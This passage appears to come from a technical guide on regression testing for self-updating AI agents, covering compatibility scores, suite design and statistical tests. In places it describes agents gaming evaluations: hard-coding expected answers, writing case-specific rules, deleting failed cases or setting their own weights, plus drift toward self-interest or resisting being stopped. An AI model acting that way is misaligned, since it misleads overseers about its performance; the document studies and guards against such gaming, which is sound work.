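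Open-ended work, such as a summary or a marketing plan, has no single right answer. Echterhoff and colleagues compare each version's output with a reference text, and suggest that a language model could act as the judge instead. Scoring by similarity to a reference can penalise a good answer that takes a different approach. A checklist is often easier to interpret. If a summary must include the deadline and the price and stay under 200 words, each requirement becomes a case that an update can fix or break. The checklist can also cover tone, since many users missed GPT-4o's tone when OpenAI replaced the model. The judge, whether a person or a model, must apply the same standard to both versions, because a change of judge can look like a change in the agent. For churn, it makes more sense to compare the decision, the files changed or the action taken than the wording, because two runs rarely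 produce identical text.

Some systems produce a ranking, and users choose their own cut-off. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) look at pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. They take the pairs that the old model ordered correctly and measure the share that the new model also orders correctly. They call this rank-based compatibility. In their example with 11 patients, the old model orders 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new model orders 25 of those 26 correctly, so the score is 0.96. They also describe two models that both rank the patients perfectly, but whose ordinary compatibility score is 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the new model's cut-off.

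The lower limit on the compatibility score also applies to rankings if AUC replaces accuracy. For the hospital-death classifiers that Bansal and colleagues trained, this limit is about 0.66, so the new classifier preserved more of the old one's ranking than its compatibility score of 0.40 suggests.

### Severity weights

All these counts treat a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong account as one failure each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* estimates risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The corresponding change to the compatibility score gives each task a weight for the harm its failure would do:

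weighted score = total weight of tasks passed by both / total weight of tasks passed by the old version

Suppose ten of the 800 tasks that used to pass are payments with a weight of 100 each, and the other 790 have a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 1,790. If the 40 broken tasks include two payments, their weight is 38 + 200 = 238, and the score falls from 0.95 to 1,552/1,790, or 0.87. If the 90 fixes have a weight of 1 each, the update does more harm than good, because the broken tasks weigh 238 and the fixes weigh 90.

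The harm from the breaks exceeds the benefit of the fixes only if a wrong payment counts as more than 26 ordinary failures, since 38 + 2 × 26 = 90. This break-even point is useful because people who can't agree on whether a wrong payment should count as 50 failures or 100 may still agree that it should count as more than 26.

The people who would bear the losses should have the most say in setting the weights, along with someone who knows what each kind of failure costs to fix. For payments, these people might be the finance team and the customers' representatives. The engineers who built the update want it to pass, and an agent that could set its own weights could make any regression look harmless. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the candidate's results.

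A weighted average can still hide a rare catastrophic failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Safety-critical industries set separate targets for catastrophic failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent's most serious failures likewise need a separate count, so that no number of small fixes can offset them.

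Weights can also apply to individual answers. Träuble and colleagues keep a stored label, such as a photo tag, unless the new label is sufficiently more likely to be right. If a break counts ten times as much as a fix, the new label must be more than ten times as likely to be right as the old one. A label with a 60% chance of being right would replace one with a 5% chance, but not one with a 10% chance.

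### Answers that were right by luck

A strict compatibility standard can protect correct answers that the old model got by luck. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. A model that knows 400 answers and guesses the rest will guess about 150 correctly, for a total of 550. If a new model knows the same 400 answers and guesses again, it will get only about 38 of those 150 right. Its compatibility score will be about 438/550, or 0.80, although it has lost no knowledge.

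Requiring success in several runs removes most of this luck if the guesses vary. The chance of guessing one of four options correctly five times in a row is about one in a thousand. Repeated runs don't filter out a lucky guess that the model makes every time. But the model will keep answering that exact question correctly, so a user who often asks it loses something when an update changes the answer.

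Luck matters less in work such as programming, where a guess rarely succeeds. A more common problem with agents is an undeserved pass. For example, the agent may have made a failing test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. If a new version tries to fix the fault properly and fails, this counts as a regression, but nobody would want the old behaviour back. Someone should therefore read at least a sample of the broken tasks before treating them all as losses.

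### Which measure suits which situation

| Situation | Measure | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users depend on what works now | Compatibility score | 0.95 |
| A team needs to estimate new failures across its whole workload | Negative flip rate, all tasks | 4% |
| People or programs have adapted to the old errors | Error compatibility, alongside the compatibility score | 0.73 |
| The updates being compared started from versions of different strength | Relative negative flip rate | 0.33 |
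| Nobody knows the right answers, or any change causes trouble | Churn | At least 13% |
| One group relies on a few kinds of task | Compatibility score for that group | 0.50 for payroll under candidate B |
| Users set their own cut-off on a ranking | Rank-based compatibility | 0.96 for the 11 patients |
| The agent repeats a job unattended | Compatibility score, requiring success in all k runs | Needs repeated runs |
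| Some failures do far more harm than others | Severity-weighted score, with a separate count of the gravest failures | 0.87 |

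## Choosing the cases for a regression suite

A compatibility score covers only the tasks in the regression suite, so an update can score 0.95 and still break something important outside it.

### Where the cases come from

The largest source of cases is work the agent already does well. A team can draw recent requests at random, run the current version on them and keep the ones it completes. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, built a replayable test set from real users' projects. The test set gives results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change. According to Anthropic, Descript runs one suite for measuring quality and another for regressions. A quality suite should contain many tasks that the agent still fails. Anthropic's guide says that a regression suite should have a pass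 rate near 100%, with tasks added once the agent has mastered them.

Every failure should become a case once it is fixed, because it involves a request that users really make and that the agent can get wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) combines such failures with core workflows in a frozen suite, which runs again whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the document collection changes. For a self-updating agent, the suite should also run after edits to skills or memory.

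Three other sources of cases need more deliberate work. The first is rare situations with grave consequences, which someone has to write because ordinary use supplies few examples. The second is tasks where users rely on the agent, which a team can find by looking for output that people accept without editing or that another program reads directly. The third is behaviour that must stay the same, such as asking permission, refusing certain requests and keeping to an output format. Anthropic's guide recommends balancing cases where a behaviour should occur with cases where it should not. If the suite includes only permission cases where the agent should ask, an agent that asks before every action will pass them all.

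A language model can draft cases quickly, but a person needs to confirm the expected answers. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past code changes and had a model write regression tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed only if the fault was present, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Every change contained a fault that the project's own tests had missed, so fewer tests would depend on a fault in ordinary work. But a team that records its agent's current answers as the right ones also risks writing tests that require the agent's errors.

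### Contracts and risk categories

Each case also needs a standard for passing. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the company using a model write "production contracts", rules with measurable thresholds, then sort its test cases into risk categories and score each category separately. That way, a gain in one category can't make up for a failure in another. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, plus some mandatory ones. Output in JSON, a data format that other programs read, must be valid every time, and the security tests allow no violations.

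A test of this idea ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, through the ordinary web interface. Code for databases and authentication stayed stable, but structured output did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. Some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code. A person could correct any of these errors in seconds, but a program reading the output might stop working.

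The trial gives no failure rates, and it mixes successive versions with models of different sizes, so it can't show how often an update causes such breaks. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. They wrote their prompts around failures they expected, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee coverage.

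### A random sample or chosen cases

A random sample supports estimates about use as a whole. If a candidate breaks 6 of 200 randomly drawn tasks that used to work, the best estimate is that it breaks 3% of such tasks for users. The number of cases needed for a precise estimate is a separate question, but even a large sample will miss rare kinds of request. If a kind makes up a fraction f of requests, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

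1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A random sample of 200 requests has a 98% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 1 request in 50, but only an 18% chance for a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000. A team that cares about a rare kind of request has to add examples of it deliberately.

Cases chosen to catch known dangers don't represent ordinary use, so they should be scored separately from cases sampled from ordinary use. If a candidate update breaks 6 of 200 sampled cases and 30 of 300 chosen cases, the combined rate of 36/500, or 7.2%, doesn't estimate how often users will encounter new errors.

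### Cases close to the edit or spread widely

If an agent rewrites its refund skill, refund tasks are the obvious place to look for damage. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of search for coding agents. It groups similar cases on which the old version consistently succeeds or consistently fails. It then runs a few cases from each group on the new version, compares the logs of the two versions' steps, and ranks the groups by how likely performance on them is to have dropped. This ranking found the groups where performance had dropped sooner than a random order did, at every testing budget tried.

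Ranking works well for deciding which cases to run first, but using it to leave cases out is riskier, because a self-update can cause errors on tasks very different from the one that prompted it, as the database advice did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark built from real Python projects, shows that a suite of tests close to the edited code can miss regressions. For each bug, the benchmark compares test results on the code before and after the developers' own fix. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it checks whether the agent has fixed the bug. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks whether the agent has broken something else. An agent's patch has to pass both kinds.

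The pass-to-pass tests catch many faulty patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined 812 failing patches on tasks where neither of its judges had flagged the tests as too strict, and about half of the patches failed at least one regression test. But SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the developers' tests on the patches that SWE-bench had accepted, and 7.8% failed (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025).

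Running every existing test still misses errors that no test covers. Wang and colleagues generated new tests and found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. Of the 77 they examined by hand, at least 22 were wrong, and 21 differed because they changed more behaviour than the developers had. *StatePortal* (2026) collects repairs of defects that a user could see on screen, similar to a game object passing through a wall. In these cases, the project's tests had passed whether or not the defect was present.

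*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, about one in five. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another task whose tests checked how a function converted special characters but not the code that later processed web addresses containing them.

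Both papers find gaps by making a plausible but wrong version of the code and checking whether it still passes the tests. A team can test its own suite the same way. If it deletes the refund limit from a copy of the agent's prompt and every case still passes, the suite wouldn't catch an update that removed the limit.

### Recorded sessions or live environments

Replaying a recorded session uses few resources and is repeatable. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each call that an agent makes to its model or tools. During a test, some steps run live with new code while the others return their recorded results. In one incident, an agent used the order number as the refund amount. The test for this incident sends the model's recorded request to the current refund tool and checks that the tool blocks it. Across six such incidents, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected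 code every time. A simpler method that replayed every step from the recording could not distinguish the two versions, because the tool never ran.

Each recording tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and their tests detected 51. These recordings could not have detected another 110, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision anyway. The other 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored.

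When an agent edits its own prompt, replaying recorded model replies doesn't test the edit, because those replies came from the old prompt, so the model has to run live. Once its replies differ from the recording, the recorded customer messages and database results no longer fit, and the test needs a simulated customer and a copy of the database.

Some environments take too much work to rebuild for every check. In Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, validating one new rule on a set of command-line tasks would have meant rebuilding and rerunning the whole task environment. The system instead checked whether the original failure returned in the next three sessions, so it had no protected cases. It is reasonable to use recordings for edits to tools, and live simulations for edits to prompts, memory or weights.

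### Programmatic checks or a model as judge

A programmatic check can confirm that the database shows the right refund, or that the agent didn't cancel an order before the customer agreed. It always gives the same result on the same run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The checks can find an unsafe step in a run that ended well, but only if someone has written a rule against that step.

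Tone, completeness and tact are hard to check with code, so teams often use a language model as the judge. At Descript, the product team defines the judge's criteria and people periodically check its grades. Fu and colleagues recommend stating what each check verifies, what it can't verify and how much confidence it justifies. In a single case, code can check the refund while a model judges the apology.

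Judges can also make errors that look like regressions. In a study by Tayebati and colleagues, judges marked an agent down for using the harmless reading tools that came with its self-updating system. In one sample, the judges blamed these tool calls in 14% of their written explanations and wrongly gave 31 scores of zero. After the researchers told them to treat the tools as neutral, the share of explanations blaming the calls fell to 0.17%, and only one score was wrongly zero. If an update introduces a new tool, this kind of error lowers only the new version's scores.

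### Measuring tendencies without a right answer

Some behaviour that must not change is more a tendency than a set of correct answers. For example, a retrained agent might become slightly more likely to seek access it doesn't need, or slightly less willing to let its operator stop it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls such stable tendencies a model's disposition and measures how far a change in the model shifts them.

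The method starts with 30 questions about one tendency, each worded six ways, for a total of 180. A separate set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. The old and new versions each answer every prompt twice, and another language model classifies each answer as acceptable or not. Drift is the change in the share of acceptable answers between versions. The difference between one version's two sets of answers shows how much this share varies by chance. For the questions about self-interest, that difference was typically about 3 percentage points.

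The method's detection limit is a drift of 2.8 standard errors, which it would find 80% of the time. With 30 questions, the limit was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the tendency. It was lowest for a model that gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time and so varied little. For harmful requests, the limit was 11 to 23 points, so a fall in refusals from 87% to 80% would more likely than not go undetected. Halving the limit takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because most of the noise came from the models' answers.

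The judge's fixed errors can shrink a real change between versions, even when the same judge grades both. Kaplan argues that these errors cancel, which is true when nothing has changed. One of Kaplan's classifiers flagged only 77% of known harmful medical answers. If it never flagged a safe answer, a 10-point rise in harmful answers would show up as a 7.7-point rise.

The model's settings matter even more. Kaplan retrained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. The model's drift on self-interest was 30 points with reasoning switched off, but 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when it reasoned step by step before answering. An agent that shortens its own reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests missed, so the suite should cover every reasoning setting the agent may use.

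A single total can hide drift as well. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the overall score changed by no more than the noise, but the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. That estimate came from few questions, and a later test with new questions showed a drop of 12 points.

The instrument has so far measured only two small open models in chat, after deliberate retraining. Putting 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt produced no detectable drift, so there is little evidence yet on how well the instrument would detect changes caused by an agent's memory or instructions.

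### Dividing 500 cases for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop's agent handles orders, refunds and account changes, and the shop can afford a suite of 500 cases. The current version passes all of them. One possible division is:

| Part of the suite | Cases | A regression it would catch | A regression it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of requests the agent now completes | 200 | A new validation step that blocks 3% of ordinary requests | Refunds to gift cards fail, affecting 1 request in 2,000 |
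| Past failures, now fixed | 80 | The agent again uses an order number as a refund amount | A fault that nobody has reported |
| Rare cases with grave consequences | 70 | The agent sends a payout to an account named in a forged email | A danger that nobody has imagined |
| Tasks people no longer check | 90 | Wrong totals go straight into the accounts | Errors on tasks that people have only recently stopped checking |
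| Behaviour that must not change | 60 | The agent cancels orders without asking | A slight fall in how often it refuses |

The random sample gets the most cases because it is the only part that supports an estimate for all customers. A step that blocks 3% of requests would break about six of the 200 cases, with only a 0.2% chance of breaking none. The gift-card fault has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, so someone would have to add a case for it to another part of the suite.

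The 70 grave cases could cover seven dangers with ten cases each. The last 60 could include 20 each on permission, refusals and format. The agent should ask first in half the permission cases and act without asking in the rest. Twenty refusal cases would be enough to detect a collapse, but Kaplan's results suggest that even 35 are too few to detect a gradual decline, which would take a separate, larger set of questions.

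Suppose customers complain about slow refunds, and the agent adds the rule "always issue refunds immediately" to its prompt. Ordinary refunds still work, so all 200 random cases pass. But the agent no longer asks permission in eight of the ten cases where it should, and it exceeds the refund limit in six of the grave cases. The total is 14 breaks in 500, a compatibility score of 0.97. Anyone who looked only at that score would probably accept the update, but the separate scores show that the agent has almost stopped asking permission.

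The right balance between cases where a mistake would be serious and cases picked at random depends on the business. A shop whose agent can't make payments would need fewer of the serious cases and could use a larger random sample.

### Keeping cases hidden from the agent

The agent needs some failures to learn from, but they should come from outside the 500 cases. Otherwise the agent could write a rule such as "order 4417 is not refundable", which passes a case without fixing the underlying problem. The agent has already learned from the original versions of the 80 past failures, so the suite should use new versions with different names, amounts and wording.

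Public benchmarks are a poor source of hidden cases because their answers may be in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave this as one reason for dropping the benchmark in February 2026.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the suite or its judges. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, an agent can propose rules for its own behaviour, but it has no tool for editing the evaluator, the acceptance rule, the stored cases or the record of accepted changes. The suite won't stay secret for ever, because the agent learns a little about it from each decision, even if it sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

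### Retiring a case when the right answer changes

If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, a case that requires the agent to accept a return on day 20 will mark the right answer as wrong. The person responsible for the returns policy should correct the case when the policy changes, and record the date and the reason.

It is harder to decide whether a test case is out of date after a candidate update has failed it. Charoosaei and colleagues note that when a test fails, a developer has to work out whether the code has regressed or the test is wrong, which can mean examining recent changes to both. By then the team may also want the update to pass, which can make an inconvenient case look out of date. Recordings can give earlier warning. For example, Chronicle flags a recording for replacement when the agent calls a replayed step more or fewer times than before.

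A case may also have been too strict from the start. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* loosens such tests under three conditions. At least one of the new tests must still fail on the unfixed code, the developers' fix must pass every test, and every patch that passed before must still pass. The same conditions work for an agent's cases, with a known bad answer in place of the unfixed code and a known good one in place of the fix.

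The agent can suggest that a case is out of date, but someone else should decide whether to remove it. Otherwise the agent could get a perfect score by removing every case it failed.

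## Telling real regressions from chance

An agent that hasn't changed can still appear to break tasks, because it may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of success on every task in a suite, and a team compares it with an exact copy of itself, running each once. The chance that the original passes a given task and the copy fails it is

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

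The copy seems to break 16% of the tasks and fix another 16%. An acceptance rule that allows no negative flips would almost certainly reject it. Even with only ten tasks, the copy would have about a one in six chance of being accepted.

The number of chance flips depends on how success rates vary across tasks, as well as on the average score. An agent that always passes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest also averages 80%, but an identical copy would break nothing. If 250 of the 1,000 tasks in the running example had a success rate of 0.8 and results on the others never varied, an unchanged agent would produce about 40 breaks and about 40 fixes, whereas the candidate fixed 90 tasks.

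### How much an unchanged agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 coding agents, combining three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it had mixed results on about 37% of them. A much stronger agent, which solved 64% of the tasks in an average run, still had mixed results on 27%.

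Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Setting it to zero didn't reduce the variation in scores in these experiments. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word, which then influences the rest of the run. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before the texts diverged. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

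Lowering the temperature may make answers more consistent without making a comparison more precise. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to search for documents. Setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison (its typical chance error) stayed at about 2.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

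A team can measure the variation in its own agent as Kaplan did, by comparing two runs of the same version. On Kaplan's questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval (a range that should contain the true difference 95% of the time) excluded zero for two of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance. The team should also run the old and new versions side by side on the same system, because Kaplan's readings for one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

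### Repeated runs and the Reliable Change Index

Running a task several times gives a success rate for each version instead of a single pass or fail. Cacioli decides whether that rate has really changed by adapting the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Each version answers every question ten times, and then

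index = (new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference

To estimate the error, Cacioli splits each version's ten answers into two sets of five and measures how closely the two sets' scores agree, as a reliability between 0 and 1. Each version's standard error is the standard deviation of its success rates across questions, multiplied by √(1 − reliability). The standard errors were 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1, so the standard error of the difference was √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.

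If the old model answers a question correctly eight times out of ten and the new one five times, the index is

(0.5 − 0.8) / 0.085 = −3.5

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, because normally distributed errors would exceed those limits only 5% of the time. Performance on this question has therefore deteriorated. If the new model had answered correctly seven times, the index would have been −1.2, and the drop would have counted as noise.

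The index uses the same error estimate for every question. Many test questions were answered correctly every time or never, and these lower the estimate. It is therefore much too low for questions that the models answer correctly only some of the time. In the example, the two versions together gave 13 correct answers out of 20. If both had a true success rate of 0.65, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 10) = 0.21. The index would then be −1.4, so the drop from eight to five correct answers would not count as reliable.

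Cacioli reports finding even more change when estimating the error separately by difficulty, and concludes that the single estimate is cautious. But grouping questions by their observed scores leaves little spread within each group, which may make the error look smaller than it is. For individual cases, calculating the error from each case's own runs seems safer.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method, which is to run each version once at temperature zero ("greedy" evaluation) and count the flips. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42%). Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single runs, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Cacioli's abstract gives this figure as 25% of the unchanged questions, but the 83 are only about 5% of those.

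A single run can easily miss a real change. If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, both versions will still usually pass. But the 42% depends on the same single error estimate, so some of the "missed" changes were probably chance differences between two sets of ten answers.

The regression to the mean that Cacioli saw in grouped questions can also occur when a team chooses protected cases by their past results. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of success on each of 100 tasks. After ten runs, it will have a perfect record on about 11 of them by luck. If a team protects those 11 tasks and runs the same agent ten more times, the average success rate on them will fall from 1.0 to about 0.8. On Cacioli's index for the Llama pair, a fall of that size counts as a reliable deterioration. To avoid this error, the team can choose the protected cases with one set of runs and measure the old version's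 success rate with another.

### Whether the net gain is real

In the running example, the candidate fixes 90 tasks and breaks 40. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, shows whether chance could explain the difference. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes its use for comparing two classifiers, and it works the same way for two versions of an agent. The 870 tasks with the same result under both versions drop out. If the update had made no difference, each of the other 130 tasks would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 130 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

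(fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks) = (90 − 40)² / 130 = 19.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a value this high less than once in 10,000 comparisons. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. With this correction the value is 18.5, so the net gain is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

When only a few tasks change outcome, an exact calculation is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, eight fixes and one break. If each of the nine changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 20/512, or about 4%.

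Repeated runs of a task don't count as separate tasks in this test. Counting ten runs of each of 1,000 tasks as 10,000 cases would make the result look far more certain than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them. If the overall figure is a plain average, the other four tasks together slightly favoured the losing configuration. The author reran each task three times and averaged the repeats, leaving five paired observations.

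McNemar's test can't show whether 40 breaks are acceptable. An update with 190 fixes and 140 breaks has the same net gain of 50 and still passes easily, with a statistic of 7.6. If an update has 40 fixes and 40 breaks, the statistic is zero, even if every break is real and permanent.

### Whether the breaks are few enough

A small or noisy test rarely detects harm, so finding no significant harm is weak evidence that an update is safe. If an update breaks three of 20 tasks and fixes none, the exact test gives a 25% chance of a split at least that uneven when breaks and fixes are equally likely. The result isn't significant, even though the update broke 15% of the suite.

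In a non-inferiority test, the team first sets a margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept, and adopts the update only if the data rule out a larger loss. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this test with a rule that blocks an update only if its harm is statistically detectable. In one of the paper's examples, an update lowers the average score by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The rule would release this update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

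The team has to set the margin before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the update meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points to compare accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

For the running example, the team could apply the test to the 800 tasks that the old version passed. It runs the old version on them again, because some of the candidate's 40 failures may be chance flips that the old version would also have had. Suppose the old version fails 24 of them this time:

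| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes again** | 746 | 30 |
| **Old version fails this time** | 14 | 10 |

The candidate fails 5% of these tasks and the old version 3%, so the estimated loss is 2 points. The standard error comes from the 44 tasks on which the two runs disagree, and is approximately √44 / 800, or 0.83 points. The upper limit on the loss, with 95% confidence, is

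2 + 1.645 × 0.83 = 3.4 points

The update passes if the team set a margin of 4 points but fails if it set 3, even though the estimated loss is only 2. The team would need about 1,500 previously successful tasks to bring the limit below 3 points at the same failure rates.

This test covers only the average over the protected tasks, so a case that must never break needs a separate check.

Sometimes the evidence supports neither accepting nor rejecting an update. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore uses "inconclusive" as a third verdict alongside "pass" and "fail". Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes. When two versions are compared, however,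 a "pass" means only that a sufficiently large test found no significant drop, which is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test provides.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an update breaks none of n protected cases. If its true break rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest break rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

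(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an update breaks none of 100 test cases, the result supports a claim that it breaks fewer than about 3% of such cases. Supporting a claim of "under 1%" takes about 300 cases with no breakage. Some papers use a two-sided 95% interval, which raises the limit from about 3/n to about 3.7/n, where n is the number of cases. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a limit of 0.092% after seeing no harmful releases in 4,000 trials.

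If all 200 randomly sampled requests in the online shop's 500-case suite still work, then by this rule the break rate for ordinary requests is probably below 1.5%. But the suite has only ten cases for each grave danger, and ten clean results are compatible with a break rate of up to 26%.

Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good updates. An update that breaks only 0.5% of working cases has a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a break. A larger suite can allow a few breaks and still support the same claim:

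| Breaks observed | Cases needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The team must choose the number of cases beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the total looks good enough, the 95% figure no longer holds.

Random failures make a perfect result even harder. An unchanged agent with a 99% success rate on each of 300 protected cases would fail at least one about 95% of the time. A rule that allows no new failures is therefore practical only for cases that the old version passes almost every time.

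### Related cases, noisy judges and many subgroups

These calculations assume the cases are independent, and test cases often aren't. If 300 cases are 50 requests in six wordings each, an update that breaks one wording will probably break the others. In the worst case, 300 cases with no breaks count as only 50 independent cases, and the upper limit on the break rate is 6%.

Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. One way to account for related questions is to repeatedly draw whole groups of them at random from the suite, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Kaplan uses this method, keeping all the wordings of a question together.

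A language model acting as judge also adds noise. When Kaplan's judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. That small inconsistency still matters under a strict rule. At that rate, about 15 of 1,000 pairs of identical replies would get different labels, and seven or eight of those would look like breaks. A team can check for this by having the judge grade the same outputs twice.

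Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, one for each kind of task, and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Holm procedure reduces that chance to at most 5%. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 for the strongest, 0.05/19 for the next, and so on.

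Correcting for multiple tests suits a search for changes, but it makes a rule that blocks only detectable harm even more lenient. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lowered the score in one subgroup by 2.2 points, just over the allowed margin of 2. Such a rule released the update in 92.7% of trials with one subgroup, and in 99.7% with 32 subgroups and the correction. A non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The lenient rule would block a much larger drop more often.

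If an update must pass a non-inferiority test in every subgroup, the tests need no correction for multiple testing. A harmful update would have to pass in the subgroup it harms, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good updates also fail more often under this rule. An update with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent subgroups has only a 12% chance of passing in all of them. Choosing among many candidates on the same cases, or testing one update after another, does require a correction.

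If subgroups are small, it may be impossible for any update to pass. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points. It rejected every update. Their formula makes no assumption about how often the two versions disagree, so with 36 images, an update would have to score about 38 points higher than the old version to show that it wasn't 3 points worse. An ordinary paired calculation needs about 150 cases per subgroup if the versions have equal scores and disagree on only 5% of cases.

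### More cases or more runs

With a fixed budget, a team can test more cases or run each case more often. For an estimate of average performance, Miller gives the variance of the difference between two versions as

(variation between cases + old version's run noise / K + new version's run noise / K) / n

where n is the number of cases and K is the number of runs of each case under each version. More runs reduce only the run noise, while more cases reduce everything. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, spending those extra runs on ten times as many questions would lower it to 4.2.

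Ning and colleagues found the same pattern in practice when they compared three ways of using about 34 million tokens. Testing 446 questions gave a standard error 33% lower than testing 174 questions with five answers from each set of documents, and 12.6% lower than testing 298 questions with an extra search run for each. The 446-question test needed more than twice as many searches as the one with repeated answers, so it wasn't clearly better value for money. The experiment covered only one pair of search methods.

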